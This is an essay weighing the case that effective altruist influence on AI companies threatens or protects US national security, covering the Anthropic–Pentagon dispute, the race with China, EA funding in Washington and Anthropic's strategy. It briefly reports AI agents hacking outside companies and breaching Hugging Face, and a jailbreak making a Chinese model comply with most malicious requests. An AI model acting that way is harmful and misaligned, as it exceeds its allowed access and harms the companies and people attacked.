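Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the essay under the title *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The member who posted it called it well-informed and said effective altruists had to be ready to answer it, but later rejected its conclusions. One commenter found it odd to portray the movement as content with human extinction when it is "almost obsessively" concerned with preventing it. This fairly describes the movement's public priorities, though Hendrycks has a partial answer. Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished risks to humans from risks to all intelligent life originating on Earth, and someone who cares mainly about the second kind of risk could work hard on AI safety without putting humans first.

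The same commenter noted that a utilitarian has reasons to want humans to stay in control, since AIs may feel nothing, may suffer, or may build a bad future. Another argued that even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the universe should oppose rushing, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not maximize anyone's well-being. A third replied that an AI could be very good at maximizing its own well-being and still wipe out humanity. The argument against rushing is strong today because nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. It would be much weaker if researchers solved that problem, which is when Hendrycks expects the conflict to arise.

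Some commenters criticized Hendrycks's philosophy. One wrote that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, so disliking its conclusions does not prove it wrong. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. A commenter complained that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Problems with Eigenism do not answer the objections to utilitarianism, but they make it harder to treat Eigenism as common sense and utilitarianism as extremism.

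Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism on AI development "an insider threat", security officials' term for trusted people who turn their access against the organization or country they serve. He suggests that once AI systems can do most AI research and companies depend less on individual employees, the US government might "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats within AI companies". Governments normally identify insider threats by conduct, foreign contacts or vulnerability to pressure. Hendrycks would have them also consider a person's moral philosophy, but he does not explain how officials would tell a utilitarian who might gamble with human survival from one who would not.

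## The case that effective altruist influence weakens national security

Critics who call effective altruism a security problem usually make one of three practical claims: that executives with EA ties are trying to decide how an elected government uses a military technology, that EA-funded campaigns for AI regulation would give China the lead in AI, or that a small network of donors has placed like-minded people in government and in the think tanks that advise it. Few go as far as Hendrycks, who proposes screening AI companies for utilitarians.

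Officials tend to treat the complaint about executives and the complaint about China as one, although the first concerns control and the second concerns pace. A general might want unrestricted use of AI models and also want Congress to slow their development until they are reliable. An investor might want development to go as fast as possible and still think a company is free to turn down military work. The two complaints are also in tension, because people who call for regulation want elected officials to take decisions away from executives.

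### Control over military use

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with a statement, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces. He demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier whose product could be manipulated or disrupted.

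A serious democratic objection is that when a company forbids what the law allows, it replaces the judgment of voters, Congress and the courts with its own. Voters can remove a president, Congress can restrict surveillance or weapons, and courts can enforce those restrictions, but the public cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive. AI also gives a supplier more lasting power than most military products do. A missile manufacturer has no say in where the missile goes after delivery, whereas an AI company can train its model to refuse certain requests and may keep updating it for years.

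The company's limits amount to a veto only if they constrain real operations and the military has no ready substitute. The best evidence on substitutes is Hegseth's order, which kept Anthropic's services for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition". This suggests that the department could not replace them immediately. The evidence that the limits constrained operations is weaker. Anthropic's terms ruled out two kinds of use but did not require commanders to get its permission for each mission, and commanders could look for another company willing to support those two uses.

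Anthropic's defenders reply that suppliers routinely set contract terms. Software licenses commonly restrict what a buyer may do, and long-standing US defense procurement rules direct officials to buy commercial software on the seller's customary terms unless those terms conflict with procurement law or fail to meet the military's needs. The exception allows the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but Hegseth went further and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

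Critics can answer that most license terms protect a seller's copyright or limit its liability, and don't restrict how an army fights. The distinction is fair, but it would apply equally to a supplier motivated by pacifism or fear of lawsuits. Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives" would also be just as strong if the executives had no connection to effective altruism.

### The September 2026 attacks and the race with China

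The administration's campaign against the movement followed calls for a slowdown from inside the industry. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk joined Dario Amodei in asking for slower development after several episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies. On September 14, President Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He also called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

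Scribner reports that an X account for the Pentagon's chief technology officer then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Under Secretary Emil Michael blamed concern about AI safety on an entrenched and "pretty dystopian" ideology in a Fox News interview. In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) describes a picture released on September 16 that showed Trump with a raised fist and a caption promising that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

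The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser from outside the White House began circulating there. Curi and Caputo obtained the memo, in which the adviser accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo lists Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, although he was a donor and adviser rather than a founder.

Very little of this concerns China. Michael's reported remarks are about ideology, and Scribner attributes the China argument to the administration as a whole. That argument comes mainly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who spent Trump's first year as his AI czar and still advises him. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, says Sacks built the president's AI agenda on treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the overriding threat. In May 2026 the White House was worried enough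 about Anthropic's Mythos model to consider a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the review could slow American labs as China raced ahead, and Trump weakened the plan.

How much a delay matters depends on its form. Suppose American labs are six months ahead. A 90-day hold on every release would halve their lead in public products, but that lead would shrink no further if the labs kept developing new models during each review. The Pentagon could also use a model while the public waited. A rule that cut the speed of American progress by a fifth would be far worse, because a six-month lead would vanish in 30 months and China would then pull further and further ahead. The argument holds even if AI is dangerous, since that would be more reason to worry about a less cautious government getting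 it first.

The argument requires that EA-backed rules would cause a delay comparable to the US lead, that China would not slow down too, and that the movement is behind the demand for rules. Sacks defended the last point in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by EA billionaires. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. She found that a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

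The concentration of funding is the strongest evidence for Sacks's position. But Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying risks as well as for campaigning about them. The money also pays for technical work by groups such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

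Other billion-dollar figures are easy to confuse with Weiss-Blatt's. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in grants in a single year, but across all causes. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) refers to a $1 billion AI effort that the funder is considering.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A single comparison between two countries cannot show what caused the difference. He would need to show that American opinion changed as the spending did. Adelstein, the blogger whom Hendrycks criticizes, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' concerns. But a *Politico* poll cited by Forlini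 found that, by September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which weakens that reply. The donors may have helped spread that fear, but so did the heads of the AI companies and the hacking incidents.

Bloggers have argued about how much AI safety measures would affect the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that anyone who expects superintelligence should care a great deal about who builds it first, but judges the effect of safety measures "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that China's leaders have an extraordinary record of redirecting capital once they see a strategic opportunity, so their current lack of belief in human-level AI may not last. This is a good reason not to count on Chinese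 caution, but it doesn't show that a particular American rule would cause much delay.

Whether effective altruist influence shortens or lengthens America's lead over China is uncertain, largely because of computer chips. Many effective altruists support export controls that keep the most advanced chips from China, and so do national security hawks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Such controls slow China without slowing American labs, so a person who wants both chip controls and safety rules could lengthen the lead overall. Even Strange Loop Canon, which disputes the case for safety rules, accuses some critics of that case of making convoluted arguments that beating China means selling it top Nvidia chips.

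Stan's report also complicates the claim that donors want to hold American AI back, because the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A slowdown that ruined those companies would ruin the donors' plans. Critics could reply that expensive rules hurt small rivals more than Anthropic, which would give the donors a financial reason to want such rules. The administration also has a motive besides China, since Forlini reports that it fears a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares have lifted.

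### The network in Washington

The claim about placement became prominent in 2023, when *Politico*'s Brendan Bordelon reported that "a small army of adherents" had descended on Washington and was dominating its approach to AI. He quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration", as VentureBeat recounted in early 2024. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another account of the movement's influence in the capital, a researcher complained that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which suggests that the donors have power in a small field.

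The best-documented channel is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in government. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start and that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay these fellows' salaries. Many fellows later get permanent government jobs, so the effect can continue after the grant ends.

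Critics have a stronger example in RAND, a think tank that does much of its research for the government. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, has long-standing ties to effective altruism. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action due the following week. According to VentureBeat, he remained a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of that year. He therefore had a formal role in governing one AI company while his staff helped shape federal AI policy. Trustees hold no financial stake, but even someone with no interest in effective altruism might object to the overlap.

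To establish harm to national security, critics would also have to show that the fellows and researchers share the donors' views, act on them against their employers' wishes, and change policy for the worse. Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not screen for ideology and lets hosts direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagree about both effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI. Marek Posard, a RAND researcher who considers the movement's philosophy a distraction, told VentureBeat that RAND is not set up to let anyone push an ideological agenda.

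Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that outsiders had duped officials. He said many of those officials had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. Beall's company took no philanthropic money, but he was defending policies he had helped write.

The network is most clearly connected to export controls. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow's work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another's research on them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had helped with the bill. If the network did influence these policies, it was working to slow China down, which complicates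 the argument about China.

Horizon's defenders add that industries and foundations commonly pay for policy work, and that its main donors are known. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funder. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, especially since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But opponents of regulation have similar conflicts. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed an operation worth over $100 million to punish candidates who favor tougher AI rules, and that the president's science council includes the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

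Coefficient Giving has made its lobbying more visible. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), it announced a post covering AI policy and government relations. Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works to speed up science and technology and that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on.

### Congressional letters about AI advocacy

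Members of Congress were questioning the network's influence before 2026. Sumability's *Lawmakers Scrutinize NIST Over AI Safety Research Grants and Standards* reports that House Science Committee members criticized a planned partnership between RAND and the federal standards agency NIST. They complained that grants were handled secretively and that safety research lacked evidence and peer review. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) records Senator Ted Cruz's warning in late 2024 that foreign-inspired AI rules would "set the U.S. behind China". One of his targets was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that began at Bostrom's Oxford institute. The group told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent".

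The 2026 letters are mostly about China and data centers. In June, three House Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science council for a briefing on foreign campaigns to slow American AI (The Washington Times, 2026). On July 21, six members of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups were breaking disclosure laws (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Their letter named Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds Marxist organizations. Senator Tom Cotton made a similar request about Singham's network, according to ICNL, a nonprofit that tracks such inquiries.

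The July letter does not mention effective altruism or its main donors. One of its complaints is that Chinese and Russian state media oppose American export controls, which many effective altruists support. It also requests a check on whether groups lobbying on AI should register as foreign agents, but this could reach an EA-funded organization only if that organization were acting for a foreign principal. No subpoena or executive order aimed at EA funding appears to have become public in 2026. Hegseth's order named the movement but applied to Anthropic, and the September memo had no legal force.

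## The case that leaders with these ties are more careful than those who would replace them

People who defend Anthropic's leaders often accept much of what critics say about the danger of AI. They argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better if the people leading the work take catastrophic risk seriously. Effective altruism matters to this argument only because people with EA ties tended to worry about AI before most others did. The argument applies equally to an executive who shares the worry but rejects the label, as Dario Amodei does.

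### The argument and its conditions

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". The argument has four steps, and each depends on a condition that could fail:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part. This requires that a worldwide halt is out of reach and that the careful people's absence would not delay the technology much.
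2. The size of the danger depends on how developers build the technology. This requires methods good enough for care to make a difference.
3. Rivals copy the safety practices of a leading company. This requires that they copy the expensive ones, and that they would not have adopted them anyway.
4. A leading company has standing with governments. This requires that it uses its standing to get stronger rules than lawmakers would otherwise pass.

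Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The argument that someone else will build it is easier to make now, with several companies in the United States and China close to the frontier, than it was when Anthropic started in 2021. Some of the alternatives also look worse. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), an Anthropic essay reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results from safety evaluations. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common trick for getting around safeguards, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures compare American labs with Chinese ones, so they aren't evidence that leaders with EA ties are more careful than other American executives.

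Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks people's opinions of the company divide over how much care can achieve. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company is great if the problems are hard but its approaches can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever is in charge. He concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

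Amodei says hiring helps spread responsible practices to other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar pressure from customers and the press. A more familiar claim is about influence on governments. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a critical post from 2025, describes the company as staying on the frontier to keep "a seat at the table" when governments make decisions about AI.

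### Work with security agencies before 2026

Defenders can point to a good deal of cooperation with the US government before the 2026 dispute. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council to help it find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. The council's 11 members came from both parties and included a former deputy director of the CIA, an acting secretary of defense from the first Trump administration, and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Another member, Richard Fontaine, was also a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

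In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had already built Claude Gov models exclusively for national security customers, signed a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department to prototype military uses, and supplied Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory. It said it had also let government specialists test whether its models would reveal nuclear secrets or help with biological and cyber attacks.

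Reuters noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a security council like Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* attributes the council to a commercial motive, securing the company's place in a well-funded sector. It adds that Claude Gov "refuses less" when handling sensitive or classified queries.

The commercial explanation is plausible, and it still counts against the idea that the movement's influence made Anthropic hostile to the military. A company whose leaders objected to defense work in principle would not have built a more compliant model for it. But the record is weaker evidence of unusual care, because an ordinary contractor would also have hired well-connected advisers and sold to the Pentagon. Anthropic's standing also did not last, as Hegseth issued his order against the company six months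 after the council's launch. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the company's relationship with the security establishment "seemingly tortured".

### Choices that cost Anthropic money

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. They include supporting export controls on chips, which Mowshowitz points out OpenAI had stopped doing, and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. The refusal is stronger evidence of commercial sacrifice because it loses sales, whereas export controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so backing them could be good business. Amodei also listed Anthropic's refusal of contract terms in its clash with the Pentagon.

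Anthropic may have given up the most by delaying Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic had the first models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had therefore restricted sales for four of the roughly eight months before a Chinese model came close.

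Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who see such announcements as marketing, since Anthropic called a model too dangerous for the public and then released a version with guardrails two months later. But a careful company would also delay a model and then release it with guardrails, so this fits both explanations. The lost revenue is harder to explain as marketing, though only the company knows how much it lost.

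Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were costly and does not regard them as schemes, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei calls these ordinary business. That description is fair, but it weakens the case that the company is more careful, because any competitor would do the same things to go faster.

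Anthropic's record of using its standing to push for stronger rules is mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version. In October 2026, however, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to several congressional offices. The draft would have overridden a significant part of state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than no bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that offering such a text as a starting point was a very bad sign. Anthropic's influence supports the case for these leaders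 only when the company asks for stronger rules than lawmakers would have adopted without it.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith gives a notably candid version of the defense. He left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's "constitution", the description of how the model should behave. He thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation. In his view, frontier companies are well placed to show what a good evaluation of danger looks like, share credible evidence of risk and support regulation, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do so. He judges that this outweighs the company's part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also says he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

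His decision did not depend only on that judgment. He thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, and he knows people working on safety at companies he trusts less. His move is therefore weaker evidence in Anthropic's favor than it might seem, and he published his reasons partly so that people would not read it as a full endorsement.

Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believes Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone. He spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could, which in brief was to get lucky or have AIs solve the problem. He would support the right kind of global ban on superintelligence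 until people understand it much better, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

Readers pointed out to Carlsmith that if he held Anthropic shares, a finding that the company should stop would cost him a great deal of money. He acknowledged the conflict and said it applied especially to the company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to keep reconsidering. The defense relies on careful leaders being willing to stop when stopping is most expensive. Generous donation plans do not remove the conflict, because someone who expects to do a lot of good with the shares also has a reason to want them to go up.

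### Do careful companies speed up the race?

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". His position seems to have changed. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, recalls an old podcast in which Amodei said companies shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than everyone else. In 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

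Acceleration undermines the comparison with "whoever would replace them" because the replacements may have entered the race for the same reason, as Häggström's account of how the leading labs began suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Each of four founders believes that joining the race will add 2 points by speeding it up and remove 3 points by putting a careful company in front. Each expects a net gain of 1 point, so together they expect to bring the risk down to 16%. But only one company can be in front. If the four are about equally careful, the world gets the 3-point benefit once and pays for the acceleration four times:

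20 − 3 + (4 × 2) = 25%

Each founder's decision looked reasonable, but together they raised the risk. The result depends on how much each new company speeds up development, which nobody has measured. In a crowded field, one more company could have little effect, but its own caution would also matter less because a rival could release an equally dangerous model. The case for its entry would then have to rest mostly on its influence over other companies.

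In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic's conduct reveals a different plan from the one it describes. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause to "burn its lead" on alignment research, and finally gamble on a pivotal act, a decisive step that changes the whole situation. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His denial doesn't settle the matter because CA23 infers the plan from Anthropic's behavior, though that inference isn't conclusive either.

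A lead could be valuable if the world fails to agree on a pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends preparing for that case and disputes the view that every careful company is obliged to stop at once. If safety-minded companies are six months ahead when AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they can stop and use those months for alignment research, with help from very advanced AIs. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but says it is hard to think of a better one if the race continues. CA23 replies that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month for this.

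Even a long lead may not give the world extra time. A company that gets six months ahead by moving faster reaches the dangerous point six months earlier than anyone otherwise would have. If its rivals keep their pace, they arrive on their original date, and the company has gained six months of research with better models. If its success makes them speed up and arrive three months sooner, everyone else loses three months of preparation. Anthropic therefore needs a lead long enough to use but inconspicuous enough not to make rivals speed up, which is difficult for a company that sells its best models to the public.

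The argument from competition can also justify continuing AI development at every later stage. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, told 80,000 Hours that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether other companies and governments would respond to a pause or dismiss it and keep racing. That is sensible for a single decision, but a leader who will stop only when others are likely to follow may never stop. The greater the danger, the harder it is to distinguish this approach from recklessness.

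In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, is not certain that racing more safely than the competition is wrong, but he argues that anyone who chooses it takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei can cite his call for slower development and his proposals for speed limits on AI that improves itself. But in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, endorsed a statement that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first".

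The objection about acceleration applies to people who found, fund or expand a frontier company, but much less to keeping a careful leader at a company that already exists. If Anthropic's board replaced the Amodeis with executives who had no fear of catastrophe, the company would still have its staff, computers and customers, and would probably race at least as hard. A person can therefore regret that Anthropic was founded and still prefer its present leaders to the likely alternatives.

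### What would show that rivals copy good practices

The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the policy was the first framework of its kind when it appeared in September 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement says the company encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so within a few months. Some critics of Anthropic agree that it had an effect. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unfriendly review of the 2026 changes to the policy, also credits it with influencing OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

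In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that similar frameworks don't prove that one company's led to the others, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Most of the remaining adopters published theirs after the summit. This timing makes Anthropic's example a good explanation for OpenAI's decision and a weaker one for the later adopters, although governments may have got the idea partly from Anthropic.

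Publishing a document also takes little effort. It would be more convincing if a rival adopted an expensive practice soon after Anthropic did, before any government asked, and kept it when customers complained. The evidence on biological safeguards is mixed. Anthropic says some companies now use similar filters to block help with bioweapons. But Amodei also says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's safeguards as a selling point against it, which suggests those rivals have not matched them. His story about recruits would be easier to believe if people who worked at the other companies confirmed it, or if internal documents showed that a company made a change because of Anthropic.

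Anthropic's influence could also make its rivals less careful. The Centre for the Governance of AI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, it would be good evidence that rivals follow Anthropic, but it would undermine the claim that this makes the industry safer.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants other companies to do the same. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the rival executives who joined his call for slower development did so within hours. But two weeks later, rahulxyz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since released models that seemed to beat their previous best. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, so Amodei will have much better evidence than he has today if rivals give outside evaluators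 the same access before a law requires it and delay a release when those evaluators object.

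## The case that concentrated power matters more than leaders' beliefs

Critics and defenders of executives with EA ties mostly agree that an executive's beliefs matter a great deal. Other critics, many of them on the left, think the debate over beliefs is a distraction. They see the real problem as a few people controlling a technology that a government considers important to military strength or national security, when hardly anyone outside their companies can overrule them.

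Some of these critics argue that any founder with that much control is a public risk, whatever the founder believes. Others argue that the companies have captured the movement, because money and careers now connect effective altruists to the businesses they ought to restrain.

### Founders, trustees and the security establishment

Structural critics regard good intentions as a poor safeguard, because outsiders cannot check them and the next chief executive may not share them. The public record does not settle how far the Amodeis agree with effective altruism, whereas voting rights are much easier to check. Anthropic's founders hold a special share that outvotes the public on most questions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design with those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and the *New York Times*.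 Zuckerberg has no documented tie to effective altruism.

In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues, contrary to the usual account, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified an oligarchy they already wanted, and that taking the philosophy away would therefore leave the oligarchs in place. This may be true of some late converts, but it fits Dario Amodei badly, because he was choosing between vaccines and tuberculosis drugs as a graduate student, years before he had a company to justify.

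Amodei himself has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and in January he and his co-founders promised to donate 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). Structural critics could reply that the founders can donate their shares and still keep their voting power.

In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), Jacob Davis argues from the makeup of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that the security establishment "didn't have to buy Anthropic to get a seat at the table". The trust then had four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, and directs the North American branch of the Trilateral Commission. The commission is a private club of officials, executives and academics, which the left remembers for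 a 1975 report on the "crisis of democracy". The trustees are supposed to protect everyone affected by Anthropic's conduct, so Davis takes the choice of trustees as a sign of whose interests the company has in mind.

Nobody outside the company has to approve these appointments. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that Fontaine's expertise matters because AI increasingly affects national security. But he is one of four trustees and has no financial stake, and a 50-year-old report is weak evidence of how he would vote.

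Some conservatives share Davis's suspicion. The American Conservative describes a leaked booklet from 2023 that placed Anthropic representatives at a closed-door workshop with senior CIA officials and members of the Australian government. The workshop was part of an effort to explore how Western security agencies could use language models. This shows early contact but not control by either side, and Anthropic's later advisory council made the contact public anyway.

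Hegseth's order against Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the view that the company and the state have merged. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI*, from June 2026, argues that the two are less divided than they seem, because both treat AI as a tool of great-power competition and Anthropic has long lobbied for export controls. But they can agree about China and still fight over who decides how the military uses a model. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic was too independent of the government, while Davis thinks it is too close. Both worry about unaccountable power, but each would be alarmed by a reform that satisfied the other.

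### What military AI companies spend on politics

*The rise of the military-technology complex*, a July 2026 investigation by Bernice Yeung in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, provides broader evidence for the structural critics' case. It mostly covers companies and investors with no known connection to effective altruism. Yeung examined nine AI companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that did. Together, the nine had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defense work in the last fiscal year.

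Between 2022 and 2024, these companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. Their lobbying on defense rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. The five biggest traditional contractors still spend far more. The figures don't show that this spending led to any contracts, since a company with a growing defense business would hire lobbyists anyway. Yeung's selection rule would also cover Anthropic, which had a $200 million agreement with the same office, so the totals don't isolate companies without EA ties.

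Changes in personnel and contracting may matter more than the donations. The deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and the Army's under secretary came from Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also increasingly buys through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting rules. It made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion, and in 2025 Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon purchasing and encouraged some use of these agreements, told Yeung they carry a "risk of corruption". The Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department did not know how many of them there were.

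### How companies could capture the movement

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry to restrain it, much like a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. He also thinks they are too willing to let AI inherit the future, so he wants "humanists" to lead instead.

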